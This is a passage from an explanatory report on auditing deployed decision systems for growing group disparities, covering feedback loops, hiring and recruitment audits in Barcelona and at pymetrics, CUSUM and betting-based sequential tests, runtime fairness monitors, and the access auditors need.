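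The same commentary describes a feedback loop that arises only when predictions help people. Suppose 30 in 100 patients of a certain type would return to hospital without help, and the hospital responds to the model's warning with home visits that cut the number to 10. The new records show a 10 per cent risk. A model retrained on them scores these patients as low-risk, the visits stop, and the number returning rises back to 30. If the hospital had visited mainly white patients, retraining could take the visits away from them first, and the disparity between groups might swing back and forth. The veterans' study could not have detected this loop, and methods for updating medical models have mostly been developed on research databases where it does not arise.

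### Seven stages of recruitment in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, uses a commercial search platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for local employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed records from this system covering about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst then searches the platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and chooses one. Most stages involve human judgement, and small disadvantages at several of them can add up to a large one.

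From registration to hiring, the process looked fair to women, although the shortlists showed a different pattern. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
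| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time work, but worse when competing for better-paid and full-time work. Two of the ratios fall below the four-fifths threshold. The agency also matched women to vacancies with a minimum salary €1,147 lower on average than men's. Women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap did not arise simply because women looked for work in low-paid industries.

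The finding of near-equal hiring is weaker than it looks, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends employers a shortlist. Employers may have corrected the imbalance in the shortlists, or the agency may have heard about only some of the hires.

These disparities do not prove discrimination. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified women and men. Gender is also missing from 24 per cent of the records. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts, not candidates, decide who is matched with which vacancy. This argument addresses preferences expressed by applying for particular jobs, but candidates may also have said in their profiles that they wanted shorter hours.

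Some of the most striking figures in the audit are the least certain. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted less than a third as often as men, but the records include only 285 of them. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the records, although that age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. This could reflect exclusion, or someone may have removed older people when preparing the dataset.

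### A gap that closed as chances shrank

Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Over the same period, the shortlisting rate for all candidates halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent. When the rates for both groups halve, the gap in percentage points halves too, even though the ratio between the rates is unchanged.

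The two effects can be roughly separated by assuming that equal numbers of women and men were in the running. A shortlisting rate of 18 per cent with a 6.5-point gap then means that about 21 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women made the shortlist in 2017, a ratio of 0.69. In 2022 the rates were about 9.7 and 8.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would have fallen only to about 3.3 points. So a little over 60 per cent of the narrowing came from the general fall in shortlisting, and the rest reflects a real improvement in women's position relative to men's. The 2017 figures are less reliable because that year's records cover only the last four months.

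Women's relative position can improve without anyone treating them more fairly. Galdón-Clavell suggests that applications grew faster than vacancies, and the mix of jobs may also have changed. A larger share of part-time vacancies, where women already did as well as men, would raise the overall ratio even if nothing changed within any type of job.

The audit could not rule out that the ranking learned from the analysts' choices, because TalentClue keeps its matching and ranking methods secret. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of any deliberate attempt to reduce the gap, and employers did not systematically give the agency information that could have improved its later shortlists. The gap was shrinking, so even if the ranking did learn from the analysts, the records contain no sign of a runaway feedback loop against women.

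### Field experiments that come close

To isolate a feedback loop, researchers have to compare a system that learns from its own decisions with an otherwise identical one that does not, but experiments of any kind on working systems are scarce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) says that field experiments on automated decision systems are at an early stage and that few of the evaluations so far are of high quality.

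*Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment in child protection. Giving staff access to an algorithmic tool reduced harm to children in historically disadvantaged groups and, to a lesser extent, to other children. This is encouraging evidence that a tool can narrow a disparity in real use. But the experiment only compared having the tool with not having it. It did not test what happens when the provider retrains the tool on cases that the tool has influenced, and the effect could later grow, fade or reverse.

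The right comparison does appear in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026), which examines systems that recommend places to eat. The researchers train each algorithm once and never again in one condition, and keep retraining it in the other, with everything else unchanged. They also measure segregation by income in the visits that residents really made, with no recommender involved. The loop's share of the added segregation is then

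(segregation with retraining − segregation without retraining) / (segregation with retraining − segregation in the real visits).

Suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.40. The recommender then adds 0.10 in total (0.50 − 0.40), and retraining accounts for 0.04 of that (0.50 − 0.46), or 40 per cent. The other 60 per cent would arise even if nobody updated the system, so an auditor who attributed the entire increase to feedback would be wrong about more than half of it.

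However, this offline study uses recorded visits by residents who did not receive the recommendations, so it cannot establish how they would have reacted. It also examines segregation by income, which is not usually a protected trait. A field version would need to run over many updates with two groups of users who do not share data, one using a retrained system and the other a frozen one. The Los Angeles policing trial lacked that separation because the algorithm and the analysts drew on the same crime records.

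### The case for testing only before launch

A provider might reasonably ask why it should pay for repeated audits when nobody has isolated a harmful feedback loop in a deployed system. Tests before launch can catch serious faults. Amsterdam's first test exposed its model's bias against non-Western nationals before the model had affected any applicants. Some early results also remain accurate over time. The readmission model's accuracy for Black and white patients differed by half a point in 2013, well within the range of chance, and the gap stayed steady for the next ten years.

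Nobody could have known in 2013 which results would last. The pneumonia model came from the same hospitals, year and method, yet its racial gap widened. Davis and colleagues conclude that a one-time assessment during development cannot assure fairness. Their evidence supports this even though it contains no feedback loops, because changes in the outside world are enough to justify repeated testing.

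Galdón-Clavell similarly argues that a single audit is "a snapshot of a moving target". In Barcelona, an auditor would have reported a large gap in 2017 and a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits of this kind and so stands to benefit from the conclusion, but the figures would show the same change whoever calculated them. The proposed remedy is for the organisation that uses the system to evaluate it continuously, in addition to tests before launch and periodic independent audits.

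More frequent testing would not have solved every problem in these cases. An auditor who checked Barcelona's overall hiring ratio every week could still have missed the disparity in full-time jobs, because it appears only when the figures are split by stage and type of job. In Amsterdam, the weakness was in the data, because the city developed its model on people whom caseworkers already suspected. A test on a random sample of all applicants, with investigators examining both flagged and unflagged cases, might have exposed the problem before the pilot. That test would have meant investigating many people without cause, even if only on paper, which is a real drawback for a project meant to reduce the number of people investigated.

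Repeating an audit also leaves less data for each check. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and still left doubt about a 22 per cent difference between women and men. A monthly check would have covered a few hundred, and its results would have fluctuated even if the model treated everyone alike. Davis and colleagues followed more than 1.5 million operations after 2013, but once they divided them by quarter and race, they had too few Asian and Native American patients to tell whether the models were becoming less fair to either group.

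## Measuring a running system and detecting a growing disparity

The veterans' hospitals and Barcelona's job service kept records that let researchers follow disparities for years afterwards. An organisation that wants to catch a growing disparity in time to act has to plan such records before launching the system. It also has to decide at what level to compare groups and how large a change should trigger an investigation.

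### What to log

An auditor needs one row for every case, including cases the system rejected. For the benefits agency in the opening example, each row should hold:

- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with the date;
- the score, the threshold and the version of the model;
- what the investigator did, including the direction of any override;
- the final decision;
- the later outcome, and when and how the agency learned it;
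- the probability, at the moment of the decision, that the agency would learn the outcome.

Storing inputs and old models lets an auditor rerun past cases, but only if both still work. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) asked the hiring-software supplier pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models. They got results for only 939 applicants because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

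The last item on the list lets an auditor correct for selective labels. Suppose the agency investigates every flagged claim and, by lottery, one in twenty of the others. Of group A's 1,000 claims, the model flags 200, and investigators find 120 faulty and 80 correct. The lottery picks 40 of the other 800, and investigators find 4 faulty and 36 correct. An auditor who counted only the investigated claims would put the false positive rate at 80 out of 116, or 69 per cent. But each lottery claim stands for 20 claims, so the 36 correct ones stand for 720, and the false positive rate is 80 out of 800 correct claims, or 10 per cent.

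That estimate is fairly precise, but the same records give a much rougher estimate of how many faulty claims the model misses. The lottery sample contains only 4 such claims, so the true number could plausibly be anything from about 20 to 190, and the model might miss anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent of faulty claims. The only real way to narrow these ranges is to select more claims by lottery.

The agency should record each claim's probability of investigation when it makes the decision, because it may change the lottery later and nobody will remember the old odds. Weighting cannot help if some kind of claim has no chance of investigation, just as it cannot help with areas that get no patrols.

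### When nobody recorded the group

Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that data protection law may stop an organisation from collecting data on sensitive traits. Even where the law lets organisations ask, many people don't answer. In the pymetrics data, 62 per cent of applicants had not reported belonging to any of the four racial groups that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

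One way round this is to infer the group from names or addresses. Errors in the inference usually make a disparity look smaller, because each inferred group contains some members of the other. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Group B makes up a tenth of applicants, and the inference is right for 80 per cent of each group. Out of 1,000 applicants, the inferred group B then contains 80 members of B and 180 members of A. Its approval rate is 54 per cent, against 59 per cent for the inferred group A. The ratio is now 0.91, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths test.

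Inferring people's groups can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the tool guesses a person's group from their postcode, and the lender tends to refuse people in poor districts. The tool will count members of B who live in rich districts, and mostly get loans, as members of A, so the auditor will be comparing districts instead of groups.

When tracking change, constant errors in inferring people's groups matter less than errors that vary over time. If the inference tool's accuracy and the sizes of the groups stay the same, the tool shrinks the measured gap by the same factor every month, so a growing gap still appears to grow. Replacing the tool partway through can create an apparent trend when the real gap hasn't changed. It is safer to ask a random sample of people for their group, keep the answers away from the staff and models that make decisions, and use them to check the tool regularly.

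### Four million applications and one misleading average

Bommasani and colleagues' main finding is about the level at which to compare groups. Applicants to employers that use pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish random people in its database from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers rarely look at the rest. The data cover 3.4 million people, who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

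The company tries to remove bias from each model before release, and its researchers had earlier reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled all the positions. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. When they tested each position separately, many broke the four-fifths rule for a group, with a difference that was statistically significant even after a correction for testing so many positions.

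| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those that failed | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to failing positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

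Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, says that 26 per cent of Black applicants and 15 per cent of Asian applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, those figures are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher, at 31 and 19 per cent.

Pooling can hide a disparity in two ways. First, opposite patterns can cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Second, the average can mislead even when the same group does worse in every job. Suppose a warehouse recommends 80 per cent of white and 60 per cent of Black applicants, and a bank recommends 40 and 28 per cent. Both fail the four-fifths test. But if 80 per cent of the Black applicants and only 30 per cent of the white applicants apply to the warehouse, and the rest apply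 to the bank, the pooled rates are 54 per cent for Black applicants and 52 per cent for white applicants, even though Black applicants do worse at both employers.

It therefore makes sense to measure each model separately for each employer and job, and then for each stage of the process, as the Barcelona records showed. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into moderately broad occupational groups, the averages again hid the failures in every group except architecture and engineering.

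Splitting the data can leave too few applicants in each position to test. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which excluded 56 per cent of positions for Black applicants and 49 per cent for Asian applicants. They expect their results to understate the problem for that reason. An auditor who tests enough subdivisions will also find some failures by chance. Without the correction for multiple tests, 17.6 per cent of positions would have failed for Black applicants instead of 10.6 per cent. Auditors should write down the levels they will test before they see the data.

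The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and didn't see whom employers finally hired, so the failures do not prove unlawful discrimination. The study is strong evidence that a deployed system had large disparities that were not visible in its supplier's averages. It does not show whether those disparities were growing, because the researchers treated the four years as one period.

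### People whom every model rejects

The data also showed how applicants fared across employers, which no single employer could see. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. This was more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the outcomes for each position were independent, and the same was true for every number of applications they examined. One reason is that the company reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models are repeatedly applied to the same results.

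For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants ignored by every firm was close to what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs and countries differed, but it supports the view that sharing a supplier adds to repeated rejection. In a simulation with pymetrics' models, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An audit of one employer would miss this pattern because it would show only one of each person's rejections.

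### Finding out why a gap changed

Once the measurements are sound, an auditor can use three comparisons to help determine whether a change in the gap came from the outside world, the operator or feedback.

The simplest is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it on the same new cases as the live one, as Davis and colleagues did with surgical records. A change in who applies affects both models, so a difference between them must come from something the operator or the updates did. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) reduces this comparison to one number:

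D = average over all periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap).

A negative D means that updating reduced the disparity on average. The paper advises checking what happened to each group, because a smaller gap is not always an improvement, as the surgical records showed. D also does not show which group is disfavoured, so it is zero if the frozen model disfavours group B by 4 points and the updated one disfavours group A by 4. Because D is an average, it is slow to reflect a growing disparity. If updating adds nothing to the disparity for six months and then adds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points in successive months, D is only 1.75 when the current effect is 6. An auditor should plot the monthly differences as well.

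The second comparison uses only cases selected by lottery, whatever the model recommended. The operator retrains another copy of the model on those cases alone. If the live model has a larger gap than this copy, the reason is probably that it was trained on data its own decisions had shaped. The lottery sample will be small, and less data makes any model worse, so a fair test also retrains the live model on an equally small sample of its usual data.

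The third is to reweight the new cases so that they resemble the old ones. Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 40 per cent of those with short ones. In group B, the share with short histories rises from 20 to 40 per cent, so the approval rate falls from 64 to 58 per cent. If the auditor counts each short-history case as 0.5 cases and each long-history case as 1.33, this restores the original mix and the approval rate returns to 64 per cent, so the drop came entirely from the change in who applied. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes methods that also separate out changes in how people's characteristics relate to their outcomes, an approach with a long history in economics.

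In the next table, the gap in approval rates has grown from 3 points at launch to 7 now. Each column shows what an auditor would measure if one particular cause were responsible for the whole increase.

| Gap now, measured with | Different people apply | Operator moved the threshold | Feedback through training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen model at its original threshold | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A copy retrained on the random slice, at the current threshold | 7 | 7 | 3 |
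| The live model, with cases reweighted to the original mix | 3 | 7 | 7 |

In practice, several causes act at once. If the frozen model's gap were 5 points and the slice copy's were 6, the auditor could attribute 2 points to changes in the outside world and 1 point to feedback. The remaining point would come from the operator's changes and whatever retraining on untainted data would have altered anyway. This division is approximate because the causes can reinforce each other.

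Feedback that works by changing people's behavior is harder to isolate. If the system's refusals have driven away group B's strongest applicants, the readings match the first column, because the frozen model is applied to the same depleted pool. Distinguishing this from an outside change requires a comparison with places or people the system hasn't affected, such as branches that adopt it a year later.

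*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) proves that the gap in error rates between groups can change even when the model and the population stay the same, because decisions alter outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients in a group, of whom 50 would be readmitted without help, and correctly leaves 500 others unflagged. The false positive rate is 50 out of 550, or 9 per cent. If home visits then prevent 25 of those readmissions, the records contain 75 apparently wrong flags, and the rate rises to 13 per cent. The frozen copy would show the same rise. Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so an auditor should run the comparisons on them first.

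### Why monthly tests give false alarms

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test will give a false alarm 1 time in 20 when nothing has changed. If an auditor runs 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. After three years it is 84 per cent. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably start to ignore real alarms too.

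Stricter tests limit the false alarms from repeated testing, but they miss more real changes. One correction halves the permitted error rate with each new test, so that the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5 per cent. With monthly tests, by the twelfth month the auditor may report a change only if chance would produce one as large no more than about once in 80,000 tests. A disparity that starts growing late would have to become very large to be reported.

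### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, uses the fact that a real change persists while chance fluctuations tend to cancel out. The auditor chooses a baseline, a slack that allows for small fluctuations, and an alarm level. Each month,

new total = old total + (gap − baseline − slack), or zero if that is negative.

Here is an example with a baseline of 3 points, a slack of 1 and an alarm when the total rises above 5.

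| Month | Gap | Gap − baseline − slack | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 8 (alarm) |

None of these months has to look alarming on its own. The total was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the change began around month 3, so the auditor should check the log for events around that time.

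The slack determines how large a disparity the auditor will tolerate. A gap that jumps to 9 points and stays there sets off this alarm in the second month, while one that settles at 5 points takes six months. A gap that settles at 4 points sets it off only by chance.

The rule gives false alarms much more often when the groups are small. If the true rates stay at 10 and 13 per cent and each group has about 500 people a month, chance typically moves the measured gap by 2 points and causes a false alarm about once every six years. With 225 people in each group, chance moves the gap by 3 points and causes a false alarm about every year and a half. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to disparities in medical models, and describes its method as an initial probe that falls well short of a validated clinical tool. It evaluates a monitor by the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting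 a real change. An organisation should calculate both for its own data before it switches a monitor on.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested CUSUM on 21 model-dataset pairs from eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and education. In each, a correction had adjusted the model's thresholds to narrow the gap in selection rates, and a simulated shift then undid 60 per cent of the correction's effect. The monitor used a limit of 10 points, a slack of 1 and an alarm level of 10.

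The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the shift and never flagged seven. The early alarms are the more useful result, since some of those models had improved enough for a single audit to record a success. The later alarms are weak evidence about real systems, because the author chose the size of every shift and all five came from the same law-school data. The monitor also compared each gap with a fixed limit of 10 points rather than with the gap at launch, so a disparity that grew from 1 point to 10 would not have set it off.

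### Betting against the system

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the model treats two groups differently. In each round the auditor draws one random person from each group and updates the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)].

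A decision counts as 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Before seeing each pair, the gambler chooses λ, the fraction of the wealth to put at risk. With λ at 0.5, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only A's member is flagged, halved if only B's member is flagged, and unchanged if both or neither are. A negative λ is a bet that B's members are flagged more often. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that keeps λ between −0.5 and 0.5 and adjusts it based on the results of earlier rounds.

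If the model flags both groups at the same rate, no betting strategy makes money on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 times the original stake is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm at 20 times the stake, with at most a 5 per cent risk of ever giving a false alarm. For a 1 per cent risk, the alarm level is 100 times the stake.

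In the benefits example, the model flags 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. A gambler using the best fixed stake, about 0.38, reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 150 pairs, and one who has to learn the stake needs somewhat more. If the rates were 11 and 10 per cent, even the best stake would need about 11,000 pairs. The number of pairs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the wait about four times as long.

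An alarm that sounds at any difference would be useless to an agency whose gap was already 3 points at launch. Chugg and colleagues let the auditor subtract a tolerance from each round's difference. The gambler splits the stake between two games. One bets that A is flagged more often than B by more than the tolerance, and the other bets the reverse. The alarm sounds when either game multiplies its half of the stake by 40. The wait then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 3 points, a gap of 5 takes about six times as long to detect as with no tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests a model against a tolerance, in audits where the auditor queries the model step by step and tries to reach a verdict with as few queries as possible.

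The method also works on data that don't represent the population, if the auditor weights each case according to its probability of selection. The bets have to shrink as the largest weight grows, so the test is slow when some cases have a very small chance of being selected.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. For a given rate of false alarms, betting almost always detected unfairness fastest. In one test, they used a fair model for 400 rounds and then switched to an unfair one. Betting kept false alarms within its guaranteed limit, while even the conventional tests with a correction sometimes gave more than they should have. The comparisons replayed stored data rather than auditing live systems, but betting's guarantee against false alarms comes from a mathematical proof.

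CUSUM and betting suit different users. CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, which is acceptable for an internal team that can check it in an afternoon. Betting keeps the risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit for as long as the system runs, which matters more to a regulator who may take the operator to court. Betting is less suited to temporary disparities. Chugg and colleagues prove that it will detect a gap that opens and stays open, but not one that opens and closes again.

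### Tools that watch every decision

Computer scientists have built runtime monitors, programs that update an estimate of the disparity as each decision happens. Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for these estimates. Under the weaker one, the true disparity has a 95 per cent chance of falling within the estimate's margin of error at any given moment, so over a long run it will almost certainly fall outside at some point. The stronger one gives a 95 per cent chance that it falls within the margin at every moment, which requires wider margins. By their formulas, after 1,000 decisions about one group, the margin on that group's approval rate is 4.3 percentage points either way for the weaker guarantee and 9.4 for the stronger. After 10,000 decisions, the margins are 1.4 and 3.1 points.

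Those figures rest on the assumption that the underlying rate never changes, which an auditor of feedback can't make. Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can always report the average of the decisions so far, but can't determine the long-run average without some assumption about how the system changes. A lender could treat two groups identically for any number of decisions and then start treating them differently, and no amount of past data can rule that out. They also describe a process that alternates between equally long periods of favouring one result and favouring the other. A monitor built on the assumption of a constant rate would report a permanent bias with high confidence.

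*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that move between states, some of them hidden from the monitor. The prototype updated its estimate in less than a millisecond in examples of lending and college admissions, so computing time is not an obstacle. But when states are hidden, the method requires an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern, and the assumption that it has already done so. That assumption may be reasonable for a mature, stable system, but it excludes a disparity that is still growing.

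*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making monitors easier to use. An auditor writes a rule such as "warn me if the approval rates differ by more than 10 points" in a notation close to the mathematical definition, and the tool plots the rates and marks violations in red. A rule for checking COMPAS took 13 lines instead of 30. When there are few cases, the tool can pull the estimate towards an expected value. If one of the first two people in a group is flagged, the raw rate is 50 per cent. Adding an expected rate of 10 per cent, weighted as 20 cases, changes the estimate to (1 + 2)/(2 + 20), or about 14 per cent.

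The researchers also connected the tool to an EU database in which large platforms report their moderation decisions. Throughout December 2025, Google's app store automatically moderated more than 90 per cent of the reported Italian and English content. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 per cent at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suspect a shortage of moderators who are fluent in some languages. Automatic moderation isn't necessarily worse for users, so the difference warrants investigation but doesn't establish discrimination. The weekend pattern could also mislead an auditor who compared a Friday with a Sunday, so monitoring windows should cover whole weeks, or whole years where business is seasonal.

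Companies can already buy such monitoring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on a schedule and sends an alert when the margin of error falls outside an allowed range. Clarify evaluates each period separately and, unlike CUSUM, doesn't add up a series of small excesses. The two best-known free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, measure bias at a single point in time.

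### Auditing a model that will change again

A thorough audit can take months, and by the time it ends the operator may have replaced the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines whether an audit can also cover later versions. In its set-up, the auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and a description of the class of models the operator might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates and looks for models in that class with the same gap. The operator may switch freely among those models. An earlier proposal required the operator to keep the same decisions on all the audited cases, which in practice left almost no room for change.

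An auditor needs more data when the operator has a wider choice of future models. For a list of 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, Ajarra and Basu's formula gives a sample of about 86,000 decisions. This is a worst-case figure, and in a test on COMPAS data a sample of 1,000 came within about 2.3 points of the true gap. But they also prove that no amount of data is sufficient if the class of possible models is flexible enough, so an operator who may switch to any model can't get a certificate that covers the switch.

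The guarantee covers changes in the model, not changes in the people it is used on. If refusals discourage some applicants, the gap could still grow in the year after an update is approved. For most operators, it is simpler to test each new version on recent cases before it goes live, and they have to keep monitoring either way.

### What an alarm should set in motion

In 2022, Davis and colleagues listed as an open question whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool, and no general rule has emerged since. The right response depends on the cause, so finding the cause comes first. Someone should check for a fault in the data, such as a form that stopped recording one group's income, then see which group's rates changed and run the comparisons with the frozen model, the random slice and the reweighted cases.

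If an update caused the change, the operator can restore the previous version within hours. If the applicants have changed, restoring it won't help, and the operator may need a new threshold or new data. Retraining on everything the system has collected is risky as a routine response because it can strengthen a feedback loop. Updating can also worsen a disparity without a feedback loop, as it did with the surgical models.

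While the investigation continues, the operator can send the affected group's unfavourable decisions to a second reviewer, or pause the system if a wrong decision would do serious harm. The operator should agree on these steps, and name the person who can order them, before launch, because a manager with targets to meet has an incentive to dismiss an alarm as chance.

Cano and colleagues also describe enforcers, programs that automatically change some decisions to keep a disparity within a target range. This would be hard to defend in hiring or lending. The program might refuse someone because of their group and who happened to apply the day before, which is direct discrimination in many legal systems. An enforcer would also hold the measured gap steady while the fault in the model got worse.

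### Small groups and late outcomes

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 per cent of a large group, and its rate for a small group has risen from 10 to 15 per cent. An auditor needs roughly 300 cases from the small group to have a good chance of detecting the rise. Collecting them takes six months at 50 cases a month, or five years at five a month.

Very small groups can make a measured disparity meaningless. In the eight-domain study, one model's gap in error rates on COMPAS data was 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and without groups this small the gap was 30 points. Excluding groups below a minimum size prevents this problem but leaves the smallest groups with no protection.

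When many small samples come from similar decisions, it is better to combine their results. Suppose 40 positions each have 10 Black applicants and select half of all applicants. Under equal treatment, about 5 Black applicants would be selected for each position, but the actual average is 4. No single position shows a statistically significant shortfall. Across all 40, however, the shortfall is 40 people out of an expected 200, about four times what chance would typically produce. This method avoids the misleading effects of pooled averages because it compares people only within each position, although positions that favour the group can still offset those that don't. For the smallest groups, an experienced reviewer will learn more from reading the individual files than from any statistical test.

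Late outcomes delay every measure that depends on knowing who was wrongly refused or wrongly flagged. An auditor should compare loans at the same age, because a loan from last month has had little time to default. Until outcomes are known, selection rates, overrides, appeals and early missed payments can give some warning of a growing disparity.

The delays add up. Suppose a lender's model starts to disadvantage group B in January, and the lender counts defaults after 12 months. The first affected loans will have known outcomes the following January, and a CUSUM monitor may need six monthly readings after that, so it would raise an alarm about 18 months after the change. If the lender retrains every month, about 17 newer versions will have followed the one that caused the problem, and nobody can examine that version unless the lender kept a copy.

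## Who can examine a running system, and with what access

To find out why a disparity grew, an auditor needs old versions of the model, a log of its decisions and the later outcomes. A single organisation seldom holds all three, and outsiders usually have none.

A system is transparent if people other than its operators have access to its results, but it is accountable only if someone must also answer for those results and someone can order a change. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) warns of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable without being so.

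### Four kinds of access

Suppose a lender's model recommends 60 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women for loans. Loan officers turn down some of these applicants, so the lender approves 57 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.79.

| Access | What an auditor would learn |
|---|---|
| Queries only | The model gives the same score to a man and a woman with identical applications |
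| Decision log | Women get fewer loans, and the gap comes from overrides |
| Records of how staff use the system | A manager told officers to double-check part-time workers |
| Model and training code | The next update will count everyone the officers refused as a bad risk |

An auditor who could only send queries would clear this lender. The disparity is visible in the log, but the auditor would also need the training code to see that the disparity is about to feed back into the model.

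Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a system, which they call black-box access. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their results depend on which ones they choose. They can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a separate filter. A company that knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to those without fixing the underlying fault. Even when a query exposes a problem, it gives little idea of how to fix it.

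The alternatives are white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect and retrain the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation, internal tests and details of how the organisation uses the system. Much of the evidence for white-box access comes from language and image models, where auditors look for rare and dangerous failures. It is far easier to learn how a lending model with 15 inputs behaves by querying it. For an auditor checking whether disparities are growing, the outside-the-box material is usually more useful than the model's internal numbers.

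*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the system itself rather than a description of it. The same test works on any type of model, and an auditor can easily repeat it. An organisation could allow outside queries every week and open its logs and code when the answers change.

### What each position can establish

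| Position | Can usually establish | Usually can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own team | How each version of the model scores the same cases, and what it learned from | How staff used the scores, and what happened to people afterwards |
| Deployer | Who applied, what staff decided and how cases turned out | Why the model scored people as it did, and what an update changed |
| Hired auditor, or reviewer under a court settlement | Whatever the agreed access allows, sometimes including both sets of facts | Anything outside the agreed scope or after the agreed term |
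| Researchers, journalists and affected people | Unequal treatment of matched cases, and harms that nobody inside was looking for | Error rates across all cases, and the cause of a change |

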